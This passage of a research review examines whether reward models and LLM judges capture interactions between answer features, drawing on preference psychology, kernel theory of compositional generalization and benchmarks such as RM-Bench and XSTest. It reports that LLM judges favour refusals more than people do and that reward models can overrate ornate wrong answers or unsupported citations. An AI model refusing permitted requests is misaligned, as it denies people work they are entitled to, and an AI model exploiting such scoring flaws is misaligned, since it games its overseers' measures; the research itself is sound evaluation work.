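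He tested the idea on another 130 people, using six traits that ranged from "rude" to "honest". He paired each with three active traits (impulsive, aggressive and changeable) and three passive ones (quiet, hesitant and shy). The active and passive traits were all roughly neutral on their own. As he had predicted, the other trait had more effect on how much people liked someone when it was paired with an active trait. People liked an aggressive honest person more than a hesitant honest one, but liked an aggressive rude person less than a hesitant rude one.

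This is the same kind of crossover as in the example of confident and hesitant answers. No rule that uses only the likableness of each trait can produce it. Self-confidence is more likable than shyness, so a rule in which a more likable trait never lowers the rating would rank the self-confident malicious person higher. To predict the reversal, a model needs to represent how active each trait is, or what people infer about how the person will behave. That inference would be an emergent attribute.

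It is less clear how often such reversals occur. Birnbaum treats them as peculiarities of particular adjectives, in addition to a general pattern that couldn't be explained by how active the traits were. His subjects were also judging people, and readers may react differently to a confident tone in a wrong answer, especially if they don't notice the error.

### New foods and sets of goods

People can also value combinations they have never encountered. In a brain-imaging experiment, volunteers considered unfamiliar foods made from familiar ones, such as tea jelly and a raspberry and avocado smoothie. Afterwards, having not eaten for five hours, they bid for the foods in an auction with a randomly drawn price. A bidder whose bid is at least as high as the price buys the food at that price. The best strategy is to bid what the food is worth to the bidder, because a higher bid risks overpaying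 and a lower one risks missing a bargain.

Volunteers imagined tea jelly, a food they had never tasted. Activity in two brain regions was lower when they had just imagined tea than when they had just imagined an unrelated food. Neurons often respond less when something activates them twice in a row, so the lower activity suggests that people imagined the new food by recalling its ingredients together. The effect was weaker in people who had tasted the new foods once. The experiment helps explain how people can judge a new combination, but it didn't test whether the value they assign is the sum of the ingredients' values.

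Economists describe the value of a set of goods with rules that include interactions between the goods. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum studied whether people consider these interactions when they infer what someone else wants. In one scenario, John had once chosen a trip with 3 days on the beach and 4 on a cruise over one with 4 days on the beach and 2 on a cruise. Participants then advised him on his next trip, choosing between 5 days of each and 8 days on the beach with 2 on a cruise. The researchers considered three rules, where A and B are the amounts of the two goods and α sets their relative importance. The last two columns give the values of the new options when α is 0.5.

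| Relationship between the goods | Value | 5 and 5 | 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, such as two brands of cherry soda | αA + (1 − α)B | 5 | 5 |
| Cobb-Douglas, such as days on the beach and on a cruise | A^α × B^(1−α) | 5 | 4 |
| Complements, such as bicycle frames and wheels | min(αA, (1 − α)B) | 2.5 | 1 |

The experiment had 480 participants and 11 scenarios, each with 16 versions that changed the amounts. In the four scenarios with substitutes, the substitutes rule's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.83 to 0.95, while the complements rule reached at most 0.49. In three of the four scenarios with complements, the complements rule did much better, with correlations of 0.86 or 0.87, compared with 0.23 to 0.41 for the substitutes rule. In the fourth, the substitutes rule did slightly better.

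People clearly recognized the interaction between complements, but they didn't clearly distinguish the Cobb-Douglas scenarios from the substitutes. In two of the three Cobb-Douglas scenarios, the substitutes rule fit their answers best. Taking the logarithm of the Cobb-Douglas value removes its interaction, because the result, α log A + (1 − α) log B, is a sum of one term for each good. No change of scale can do this for complements, because an extra wheel is worth nothing without a frame.

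Participants may not have calculated values, since a simple rule of copying the ratio in John's earlier choice fit the complements scenarios about as well as the economic formula did. Bergen and colleagues also told participants what the goods were for, which made the relationship between a frame and wheels obvious. The relationship between features of an AI answer may be much harder to see.

### Interactions in real preferences

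In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judgments people had made in ordinary life, such as voting for stories, accepting papers and giving awards for answers. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts, 317 million judgments and 42 prediction tasks, in fields from mathematics to humor.

For each task, the researchers used several automated methods to find criteria that predict which texts people prefer, such as whether tension keeps the reader turning pages (for stories) or whether every inference is justified (for mathematics). An LLM judge or a computer program scored each text on every criterion, and a criteria model combined the scores into a prediction. The researchers compared this model with a full model, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on the texts themselves. Like a reward model, the full model can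 use anything in the text, even if no one has described it.

The measure of accuracy is AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen non-preferred one. Guessing gives 0.5. An appendix uses three tasks to compare criteria models that allow different kinds of interaction. Two of the tasks involve bounties, extra points that users of question-and-answer sites award to chosen answers, and the third is creative writing.

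| How the model combines criteria | Mathematics bounties | Programming bounties | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.717 | 0.772 | 0.658 |
| Sum of curved effects, no interactions | 0.718 | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| Interactions between pairs | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.655 |
| Interactions among up to six criteria | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.639 |

Spangher and colleagues found that pairwise interactions gained 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001, which is effectively zero. Averaging over many kinds of model gained 0.003 to 0.004 on the bounty tasks, and they consider even that within the variation between random seeds. Adding explicit products of the 20 strongest criteria made predictions worse. Dividing texts into groups with separate models also made predictions worse, lowering AUC by 0.058 for stories and 0.027 for peer review. The researchers conclude that, in general, better ways of combining criteria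 don't help, but they measured pairwise interactions directly on only three of the 42 tasks.

The full model beat the criteria model by one of the largest margins when predicting which stories Reddit readers would upvote, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.665. To see where the advantage came from, the researchers predicted the full model's scores from the criteria, using a method that allows interactions, and kept the part they couldn't predict. Adding this residual to the criteria model raised its AUC to 0.773, closing 85% of the gap. On acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine learning conference, the residual raised AUC from 0.668 to 0.732, closing 59% of the gap.

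Some of the residual for stories may reflect timing rather than taste. Early posts have more time to collect votes, and posting time and order alone predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model. Controlling for timing reduced the gap between the full model and the criteria model from 0.097 to 0.037. But gaps of 0.057 to 0.089 remained in comparisons between stories posted at similar points in the order, so timing probably explains only part of the full model's advantage.

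Much of the information missing from the criteria can be put into words. An LLM wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how many votes it had received, and the researchers trained a model on the descriptions alone. This model kept 77% of the advantage that a model trained on the full stories had over the criteria model. The descriptions mostly covered plot and style. For example, they mentioned a comic twist or subversion in 41% of the upvoted stories and 31% of the others. Turning such information into general criteria was harder. An LLM wrote new criteria after studying the texts that the criteria model had misjudged, but adding them helped no more than adding criteria based on a random split of the texts.

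### Why small gains don't rule out large interactions

Birnbaum's main interaction would hardly affect AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An additive model that scores two bad traits as 0, a mixed pair as 1 and two good traits as 2 ranks these people in the same order as 1.5, 3.5 and 7.8. Pairwise terms can improve the best achievable AUC only if an interaction changes the ranking, as it does for aggressive and hesitant people. The results from Spangher and colleagues could therefore hold even if many interactions change the size of a preference. Such interactions still matter in reinforcement learning, which responds to the gaps between scores.

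Even a crossover has little effect on average accuracy if the combination is rare. In the earlier example, the additive score that matches the other three kinds of answer gives a confident wrong answer 0 instead of −2, which puts it above a hesitant wrong answer at −1. Suppose 2% of answers are confident and wrong and 18% are hesitant and wrong. Only 0.72% of random pairs then contain one of each. In those pairs, the additive score correctly predicts 27% of people's choices, while the right order would predict 73%. The error lowers accuracy over all pairs by about 0.3 percentage points, although the score favors the wrong tone for every wrong answer. Birnbaum's design gave each combination equal weight, so a similar error would have been much more visible in his results.

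The LLM judge reads the whole text before scoring each criterion, so the scores may also reflect interactions between features of the text, as a helpfulness score can. Spangher and colleagues tested for interactions between these broad judgments, whereas Birnbaum tested single adjectives, which are much closer to the simple features a developer might vary in an answer.

Noise in the judge's scores is a less convincing explanation. Noise weakens interactions more than main effects, because the product of two noisy scores contains the errors of both. If two scores are uncorrelated and measured from their averages, the reliability of their product equals their two reliabilities multiplied together. When the researchers reworded the story criteria, the judge's scores had a typical consistency of 0.84, which implies a reliability of about 0.71 for a product. Noise at that level would make a large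 interaction look smaller, but it would still be visible.

The large residual for stories is evidence of missing features, which is a different problem from missing interactions. Suppose a developer records the tone and length of each answer but not whether it is correct. Adding an interaction between tone and length won't improve the predictions much, even if tone interacts strongly with correctness. Recording correctness would improve them a great deal, even without any interaction terms, and the developer needs that record to measure how correctness interacts with tone.

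The criteria for stories similarly leave out much of what the full model uses, and combining the existing scores differently can't recover it. The missing features might add to the value of the listed ones, or they might reverse it, as malice reverses the value of self-confidence. To find out, researchers would have to identify a missing feature, such as a comic twist, and ask people to judge versions of the same stories with and without it.

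## What a trained network infers about combinations it has not seen

When labelers have judged no example of a combination, its score depends on what the network learned from other data. Under one well-studied set of assumptions, the network can fit any interaction in its training data but must score a new pair of features as the sum of their separate effects. Reward models meet those assumptions only in part, because they are built from language models whose training text already describes many of the combinations missing from the preference data.

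### From systematicity to compositional generalization

Compositional generalization is the ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers have argued since 1988 about whether neural networks have it. That year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They called this property of thought systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain why systematicity is a problem for neural networks. A symbolic system stores the sentence as a relation between two names, so it can represent the other sentence by swapping them. A network could store each sentence as a separate whole. In a language with two names and one verb, it could list all four possible sentences, but the list wouldn't explain why everyone who speaks the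 language understands all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but they objected that nothing in its design gave a reason to expect it.

Later researchers mostly tested behavior. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must translate into sequences of actions. Such tests withhold some combinations from training. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), the network trains on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", then is tested on "jump twice and turn left". The recurrent networks of 2018 handled randomly withheld commands well, but they failed almost completely on longer commands containing "jump" when they had seen "jump" only on its own in training.

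In 2023 Lake and Baroni argued that a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, could match people on a similar task. They trained it on many small artificial languages, each with four words for colored discs and three words for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. The network received some phrases with their translations and had to translate a new phrase. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network struggles with rules even slightly different from those in its training and behaves unsystematically on many problems of the kind it was trained on. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, conclude that such systems succeed only under a very narrow definition of the task, if at all.

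Both criticisms concern networks trained specifically for such tasks. Large language models handle new sentences all the time, so for reward models the more useful question is what value a network gives a new combination by default.

### Why a network may have to add

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, answer this question for kernel models. In a kernel model, a fixed transformation φ turns each input into a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the weights w in the final sum, f(x) = w·φ(x). A reward model would be of this kind if its developers froze the language model and trained only the new final layer. When training starts from weights of zero and proceeds by gradient descent, the result always has the form

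f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and training determines the coefficients aᵢ. K(x, xᵢ) = φ(x)·φ(xᵢ) measures how similar the two inputs are, so the prediction for a new input depends on which training examples it resembles.

The theory assumes that φ is compositionally structured, meaning that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. With two components, such as tone and correctness, K has only three possible values: κ₀ if the inputs share neither component, κ₁ if they share one and κ₂ if they share both. A confident wrong answer is therefore equally similar to a confident right answer and a hesitant wrong one. Under this assumption, the model cannot use anything else to generalize, such as a resemblance between two tones. Very wide networks with random weights preserve this structure even though they are nonlinear, so the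 assumption is less restrictive than it looks.

Now take a pair (z₁, z₂) that never occurred in training. Some training examples share its first component and some share its second, but none share both. The formula becomes

f(z₁, z₂) = κ₀A + (κ₁ − κ₀)A₁(z₁) + (κ₁ − κ₀)A₂(z₂)

where A is the sum of all the coefficients aᵢ, A₁(z₁) is their sum over examples whose first component is z₁, and A₂(z₂) is their sum over examples whose second component is z₂. The first term is constant, and each of the others depends on one component, so the prediction is additive.

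For a pair that occurred in training, the formula has one more term, which is (κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀) times the sum of the coefficients for that exact pair. If the factor in brackets is positive, training can set this term separately for each pair, so the model can fit any values. For example, it can learn a crossover interaction perfectly when all four cells are in the data. A new pair has no such term, no matter how well the model fits the training pairs.

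Lippl and Stachenfeld's Theorem 4.2 extends this result to any number of components:

f(x) = Σ f_J(z_J)

Here J is a set of components, z_J contains the input x's values for those components, and the sum includes J only if some training example has the same values. The model adds up one number for each component and each combination of components that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

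Some tasks are impossible under this rule. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the model has to classify pairs as matching (same group) or mismatched. It can learn the pairs in its training data. But for new pairs, the score of A with C plus that of D with F equals the score of A with F plus that of D with C, because both totals add up the same four values. So the model can't score both matching pairs above both mismatched ones.

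### The missing cell

Suppose labelers have compared three of the four kinds of answer in the earlier example, and none of the comparisons includes a confident wrong answer. If the representation encodes tone and correctness separately and nothing else, the model gives a confident wrong answer the additive score worked out earlier,

3 + (−1) − 2 = 0

instead of the −2 that people give it. The model therefore prefers the confident wrong answer to the hesitant wrong one 73% of the time, while people do so 27% of the time. More comparisons among the same three kinds of answer wouldn't help, because the model already fits them perfectly.

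The figure of 0 is exact only if the representation contains nothing specific to whole pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld use a quantity called salience to measure how strongly a representation encodes single components and combinations. With two components, each has a salience S and the pair has a salience of 1 − 2S. If the pair's salience is above zero, training puts some of the weight on pair-specific numbers, because spreading the weight out keeps the weights small overall. What the model stores in those numbers does not carry over to new pairs, a loss they call a memorization leak.

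They work out its size for an addition task. Each component has a hidden value, such as a whole number from −4 to 4, and the right output is the sum of the two values. Training includes every pair in which at least one component comes from a chosen set of p values. If the chosen values and the full range both average zero, the model's output for a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

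With S at 0.4 and only the value 0 in the chosen set, m is 0.67, so a pair with a true sum of 6 gets a score of 4. With four chosen values, m rises to 0.89. Depth makes the leak worse. In random networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, the salience of the full combination approaches 1 with more layers, and at that limit the network is a lookup table that can't generalize.

The leak makes the model's score for the confident wrong answer less accurate. If the model learns from comparisons among the other three kinds, with S at 0.4, solving the same equations gives a score of about 0.57 instead of 0. The leak pulls the score toward 1.33, the average of the three training values, and so further from −2. The model would then choose the confident wrong answer over the hesitant one 83% of the time.

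### Three features and the risk of shortcuts

When answers also vary in a third feature, such as topic, the model can learn how two features interact in one topic and apply that to another. Suppose the preference data include every combination of tone, correctness and two topics, cooking and medicine, except confident wrong answers about medicine. The model can learn an interaction of −2 between "confident" and "wrong" from the cooking answers and apply it to medicine, but it has no value for the combination of all three features. If people mind false confidence more in medicine, and the interaction there is −5, the model will score a confident wrong medical answer 3 points too high. A developer therefore doesn't need examples of every combination if people's preferences involve interactions between only two features at a time, but each interacting pair has to appear somewhere in the data.

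Training may produce a different sum even when the right one exists. Lippl and Stachenfeld show this with a task in which the context determines which of two features decides the answer. Each feature has six values, three indicating category 1 and three indicating category 2. In the hardest version, training omits every combination in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Training still includes every feature value in both contexts, so the model could learn the correct rule.

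But the omission also creates a shortcut. Category 1 is the right answer for 18 of the 27 remaining combinations in the first context, and category 2 is the right answer for 18 of 27 in the second. A model that uses only the context gets two thirds of the training data right, can memorize the rest, and then gets every omitted combination wrong. In the experiments, each kernel model got either all the omitted combinations right or none of them. Getting them right required a representation that encoded pairs strongly relative to single components. When training omitted fewer combinations, the context alone predicted only 9/16 of the answers, and a much wider range of models learned the correct rule.

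Preference data could contain similar shortcuts. If well-researched answers usually cite sources and usually win, a reward model may learn to give higher scores for the citations themselves. It would then overrate an answer whose citations don't support its claims, a combination that was rare in training.

### Tests on deep networks

The networks developers use learn their own representations, so Lippl and Stachenfeld repeated the addition and context tasks with deep networks, replacing each component with an image from a particular category. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and ResNets and Vision Transformers on small photographs. Each network saw between 20,000 and 40,000 training examples, and they randomly reassigned the image categories for each of ten repetitions.

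A conjunction-wise sum predicted the networks' outputs on withheld combinations well. In the addition task, those outputs were roughly proportional to the true sums but too small, as expected from a memorization leak. Larger training sets reduced the shrinkage, as did placing the two digits further apart in the image, which weakened the convolutional networks' encoding of the pair. In the context task, the networks did better than chance on the two easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest one, where the shortcut was strongest.

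The match is qualitative. Salience in the convolutional networks changed substantially during training, so they weren't kernel models, and the shrinkage didn't follow the formula exactly. The correct solution to both tasks was a conjunction-wise sum, so they are a weak test of whether deep networks can do anything else.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, used the same layout as the confidence example, with two yes-or-no features and one of the four combinations withheld from training. The right label depended on only one feature, so simple addition would have given the right answer. They trained a small recurrent network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and withheld reviews of one sentiment that contained the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network got 84% of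 the withheld reviews right. When training also included reviews of the opposite sentiment with the word, accuracy fell to 30.1%, because the network treated "film" as a sign of the opposite sentiment.

The same thing happened with photographs of faces. An image network trained to tell men from women classified 75% of blond men correctly when its training data included no blond people, but 60% when the data included blond women. A developer who adds examples of only some combinations can therefore make the scores for a missing combination less accurate.

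Transformers behaved differently in a later version of this test, in which Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on artificial stimuli (*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*). When the networks had learned the three cells through training, they always classified the fourth by the one feature that predicted the label. When the three cells appeared only as examples in the input, the networks classified the fourth by overall similarity to them and split evenly between the two possible labels. A language model with 70 billion parameters relied partly on the predictive feature even with the examples in its input, while one with 1 billion relied on similarity alone.

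Reward models, which learn from training, may differ in this way from LLM judges that receive a few human judgments in their prompt. But neither way of generalizing would reproduce people's dislike of confident wrong answers. A model that scored by correctness alone would give the confident wrong answer −1, the same score as the hesitant wrong one. A model that scored by similarity would give it a score between −1 and 3, the score of the confident right answer.

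### What pretraining changes

A pretrained language model may represent a confident wrong answer as misleading, much as it may represent a joke about a cancer diagnosis as callous. The answer then resembles other misleading texts, even those with a different tone and topic. This violates the assumption that similarity depends only on the number of shared components. If labelers rejected those texts, their coefficients aᵢ tend to be negative, and the extra similarity lowers the answer's score. This reduction would have to be 2 points to match people's judgment exactly.

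A combination can therefore be absent from the preference data without being new to the network. The theorem's prediction is most plausible for combinations that are also absent from the pretraining text, or that appear there but are represented by the language model only as their separate parts. Most pairs of broad features, such as a confident tone and a factual error, are surely common in pretraining text, but combinations of many specific features are much more likely to be new.

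*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model must represent concepts along separate, perpendicular directions to recognize every combination of them after training on only some combinations. If a language model encoded tone and correctness this way, it could recognize both in any answer. But φ would then lack anything like the product of confidence and wrongness described earlier, which a linear final layer needs to score their interaction.

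Developers usually train the whole network, not just the final layer, and training may create such a joint feature. Lippl and Stachenfeld note that kernel models accurately describe neural network fine-tuning under certain conditions, but they didn't test language models.

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) is the closest test so far. Its models learn from comparisons, such as which of two sports teams is likely to win. Nine teams form a ranking, and the training data contains only neighboring pairs (team 1 beats team 2, team 2 beats team 3, and so on) plus one exception, team 6 beats team 4. Like an interaction, the exception is a fact about a pair that doesn't follow from any values assigned to the teams individually.

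For kernel models, Cheng and Lippl prove that the prediction for any pair of teams not seen together in training is a difference of ranks, rⱼ − rₖ, the same form as the log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model. Training pairs also get a pair-specific term, which can store the exception. But the exception also distorts the ranks, pulling down the teams above the loop formed by teams 4, 5 and 6 and pushing up the teams below it. In some models the distortion is so large that they predict team 7 beats team 3, although neither team is part of the exception.

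Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four small language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families on comparisons of this kind between sports teams or poker hands. The models generalized the ranking when the training comparisons contained no exception. When there was an exception, they generally stayed above chance on new comparisons within the top group or within the bottom group. On comparisons between the groups, some models did well and others were wrong more often than right. Penalizing changes to the final layer's weights, a common way to preserve what a model learned in pretraining, eventually made predictions for teams 3 and 7 systematically wrong.

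The kernel theory's predictions about unseen combinations can hold for pretrained language models, at least when the parts are arbitrary names. Prior knowledge also mattered, since the models generalized better with the real ranking of poker hands than with a reversed one. A language model already knows a good deal about the features of an AI answer, so those features are more like poker hands than like invented teams.

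### Conceptual combination in language models

Phrases that are probably new to language models provide some evidence on whether the models can predict what happens to features when they combine. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) considers phrases such as "fake reef" and "counterfeit scarf", which never appear in a large text collection, and questions such as whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf. The answer depends on the noun as well as the adjective. The study found that answering by analogy with similar phrases a model has seen gives similar results in many cases but can't account for all of them, which supports earlier evidence that language models combine the meanings of the two words.

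*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the gained and lost attributes that Hampton studied in people. The dataset has 12,315 items, each with a phrase, a property and the property's type. For an apple on a toothpick, "unstable" is an emergent property and "red" is a component property, meaning it comes from one of the parts. For a rotten apple, "crisp" is a canceled property.

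Three of the tasks were to name an emergent property of a given phrase, name a canceled property of a given phrase, and write a phrase that would give a noun a stated emergent property. GPT-4o rated how strongly the phrase and each of its parts had the property. The emergence score is the phrase's rating minus the highest rating among its parts, and the cancellation score reverses the subtraction. Negative results count as 0. The table gives average scores out of 100.

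| | Name an emergent property | Name a canceled property | Invent a phrase with an emergent property |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| **o1** | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| **People** | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |

People did better than the models on emergent properties, but two of these three models did better than people on canceled ones. The models often named a property that one of the parts already had, such as "delicious" for the apple on a toothpick. The human scores come from five students, and where several answered the same questions, Song and colleagues reported the best result. When human judges scored a sample of 30 items, people beat GPT-4o on canceled properties too, by 52.6 to 43.9.

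A fourth task is more relevant to reward models because it involves recognizing properties rather than inventing them. Given a phrase and a property, GPT-4o had to classify the property as emergent, component, canceled or unrelated. It was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 81% for people. Most of its errors on component properties wouldn't matter for scoring an answer, because it labeled 59.6% of component properties emergent and so still recognized that the phrase had them. Its errors on canceled properties are more worrying. It classified 29.2% of these as emergent or component, which implies that the phrase still had them. A reward model that made this mistake would give an answer credit for a merit that another feature had canceled.

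All these models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. But developers often build reward models from smaller language models, which may still lag. Song and colleagues also collected their phrases from existing text, so the pretraining data may have included some of them. The phrases were at least unusual, since their words occurred together less often than chance would predict.

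A model's answers to direct questions are also indirect evidence about its internal state, which a reward model's final layer uses to compute the score. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) treats behavior and internal representations as separate questions. Its tests include inferences that depend on how the words combine. For example, a red car is a car, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. A language model could answer such a question correctly after reasoning about it in words, while a reward model built from the same network must compute its score in a single pass.

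## Whether reward models and LLM judges agree with people about combinations

To test agreement directly, researchers would write answers with every combination of a few features, as Anderson did with adjectives, and have both people and a reward model score them. They could then compare the interactions in the two sets of scores. They would also need to train two copies of the model, one on preference data that leave out some combinations, such as confident wrong answers, and one on data that include them. If only the first copy misjudges confident wrong answers, it failed to infer their value from other data. If both copies misjudge them, the missing examples aren't the cause.

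No published study appears to do all of this. Most existing tests lack human scores for the individual combinations, and none controls which combinations appear in a model's training data. The tests also cover systems with different jobs. A reward model usually scores one answer at a time, while an LLM judge often compares two answers and follows instructions about what to look for. An assistant writes an answer or acts for a user, without giving a score. The same language model can do well at one job and badly at another, so an error by a judge or an assistant is only indirect evidence about reward models.

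### Plain right answers against ornate wrong ones

RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for reward models, varies correctness and style separately. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the right answer above the wrong one. In Easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

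In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on human preference data and tried to make them rely less on style. They used fixed rules to create variants of each preferred answer with the same content but different formatting, wordiness or tone. During training, their method measures how much the model's preference changes when a variant replaces the original, and gives less weight to pairs with large changes. For example, a pair gets half its usual weight if the variants shift the score gap by 0.5 on average and never reverse the preference. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50. The Skywork models date from 2024.

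| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.0 | 69.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

With ordinary training, the smaller Qwen model preferred the ornate wrong answer in most Hard comparisons. Both Qwen models are small, so these scores don't show how well the best current reward models do.

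A low Hard score shows that style counts for too much, but it doesn't show whether style and correctness interact. Write s for the reward, with a first digit for ornate (1) or plain (0) and a second for wrong (1) or right (0). The right answer's lead is s₁₀ − s₀₁ in an Easy comparison and s₀₀ − s₁₁ in a Hard one. Subtracting the Hard lead from the Easy lead gives

(s₁₀ − s₀₀) + (s₁₁ − s₀₁),

which is twice the main effect of style, whatever the interaction is. The interaction appears only in the Normal comparisons. It is the right answer's lead when both answers are plain, s₀₀ − s₀₁, minus its lead when both are ornate, s₁₀ − s₁₁.

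In the earlier example, where the style is confident or hesitant, people's values give the right answer a lead of 4 in both Easy and Hard comparisons, because the main effect of confidence is 0. The right answer leads by 3 when both answers are hesitant and by 5 when both are confident, which gives an interaction of −2. Under an additive score that gives the confident wrong answer 0, the right answer leads by 4 in Easy comparisons, 2 in Hard ones and 3 in both kinds of Normal ones. A developer who saw only the small Hard lead couldn't tell whether the model had missed an interaction or liked confidence too much in every answer. The Normal score averages over styles, so developers would have to report the score gaps for each style separately to detect an interaction.

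RM-Bench also treats the right answer as the better one in every comparison. People may overlook an error or find a short answer unhelpful, so a reward model might fail some Hard comparisons because it accurately predicts its labelers' choices. Comparing models with people requires human judgments of the same texts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) makes this comparison using answers edited to exaggerate a feature such as length or jargon. These edits show how much people and models value the feature in the answers that contain it. To measure whether that value depends on correctness, researchers would need to make the same edit to right and wrong answers.

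### Alarming words in harmless requests

Some tests combine a feature of the prompt with a feature of the answer. XSTest contains harmless requests that use alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, along with similar requests that are harmful. To test a reward model, researchers pair each prompt with an answer that helps and one that refuses. Refusing should lower the score when the request is harmless and raise it when the request is harmful, so a correct model's scores should show a crossover interaction. A model whose scores depended only on the word "kill" would score the refusal higher in both cases. Prompts that ask for something people normally dislike, such as a deliberately blurry picture, could test image reward models in the same way.

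RewardBench, a broader benchmark for reward models, includes XSTest prompts in its safety section. Liu and colleagues' method raised the safety score from 78.7% to 82.7% for the smaller Qwen model and from 82.8% to 84.3% for the larger one. The score combines harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether the models erred by preferring answers to harmful requests or refusals of harmless ones.

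LLM judges seem to favor refusals more than people do. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared the choices of three LLM judges with people's on 27,734 pairs of answers. It used an automatic method to find features that distinguish the answers in a pair, then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length and the other features constant. The effect of fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing was about six percentage points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people. Because this is an average over many prompts, it doesn't show whether the judges penalize harmful help more than people do or mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require separate results for harmful and harmless requests.

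### Padding, missing content and misplaced cues

People may value extra length in an answer when it adds something and find it tiresome when it doesn't. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether LLM judges make this distinction. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and Soumik considered a tie the correct verdict. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut short. The table gives the share of padded pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

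| LLM judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

In the other 25 pairs, each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, a preference of at least +0.76. The effect of length therefore depended on what the extra text contained. For Claude Sonnet 4 the effect changed sign, although −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts. However, Soumik shortened the cut answers mechanically, which made them easy to spot. A judge could reject one for ending abruptly without noticing what was missing.

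People didn't judge the padded pairs, but two annotators compared 30 pairs that had the same content with and without markdown. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The sample is small, but the largest gaps are too wide to be explained by chance alone. The test didn't vary whether the content was right, so these gaps concern the general appeal of formatting.

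Earlier tests often added a misleading cue, such as fake citations, only to the worse answer. Those tests can catch a judge that rewards citations, but they miss the mistakes a judge makes when it distrusts citations and the better answer has them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also added citations and padding to better answers, and rewrote both better and worse answers in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones.

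One study tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Most typed decision models are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. The study left out reward models because several of the tests change the order of two answers or refer to them by label, and a reward model usually sees only one answer. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The LLM judges released in 2026 were less biased overall.

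Testing cues in both the better and the worse answer could also reveal interactions. If an angry tone lowers every answer's score by the same amount, making the better answer angry should lower the log-odds of choosing it by as much as making the worse answer angry raises them. Accuracy can't show whether this happens, because a judge that is already right 99% of the time has almost no room to improve, but the probabilities from typed decision models could.

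A changed verdict isn't always an error, either. Both answers in the tone test reached the correct result, and the worse one was only less clear and coherent. Some people might prefer the less clear answer to a clearer one in an angry or fearful tone, but the study has no human verdicts on the rewritten answers.

### Interactions measured directly

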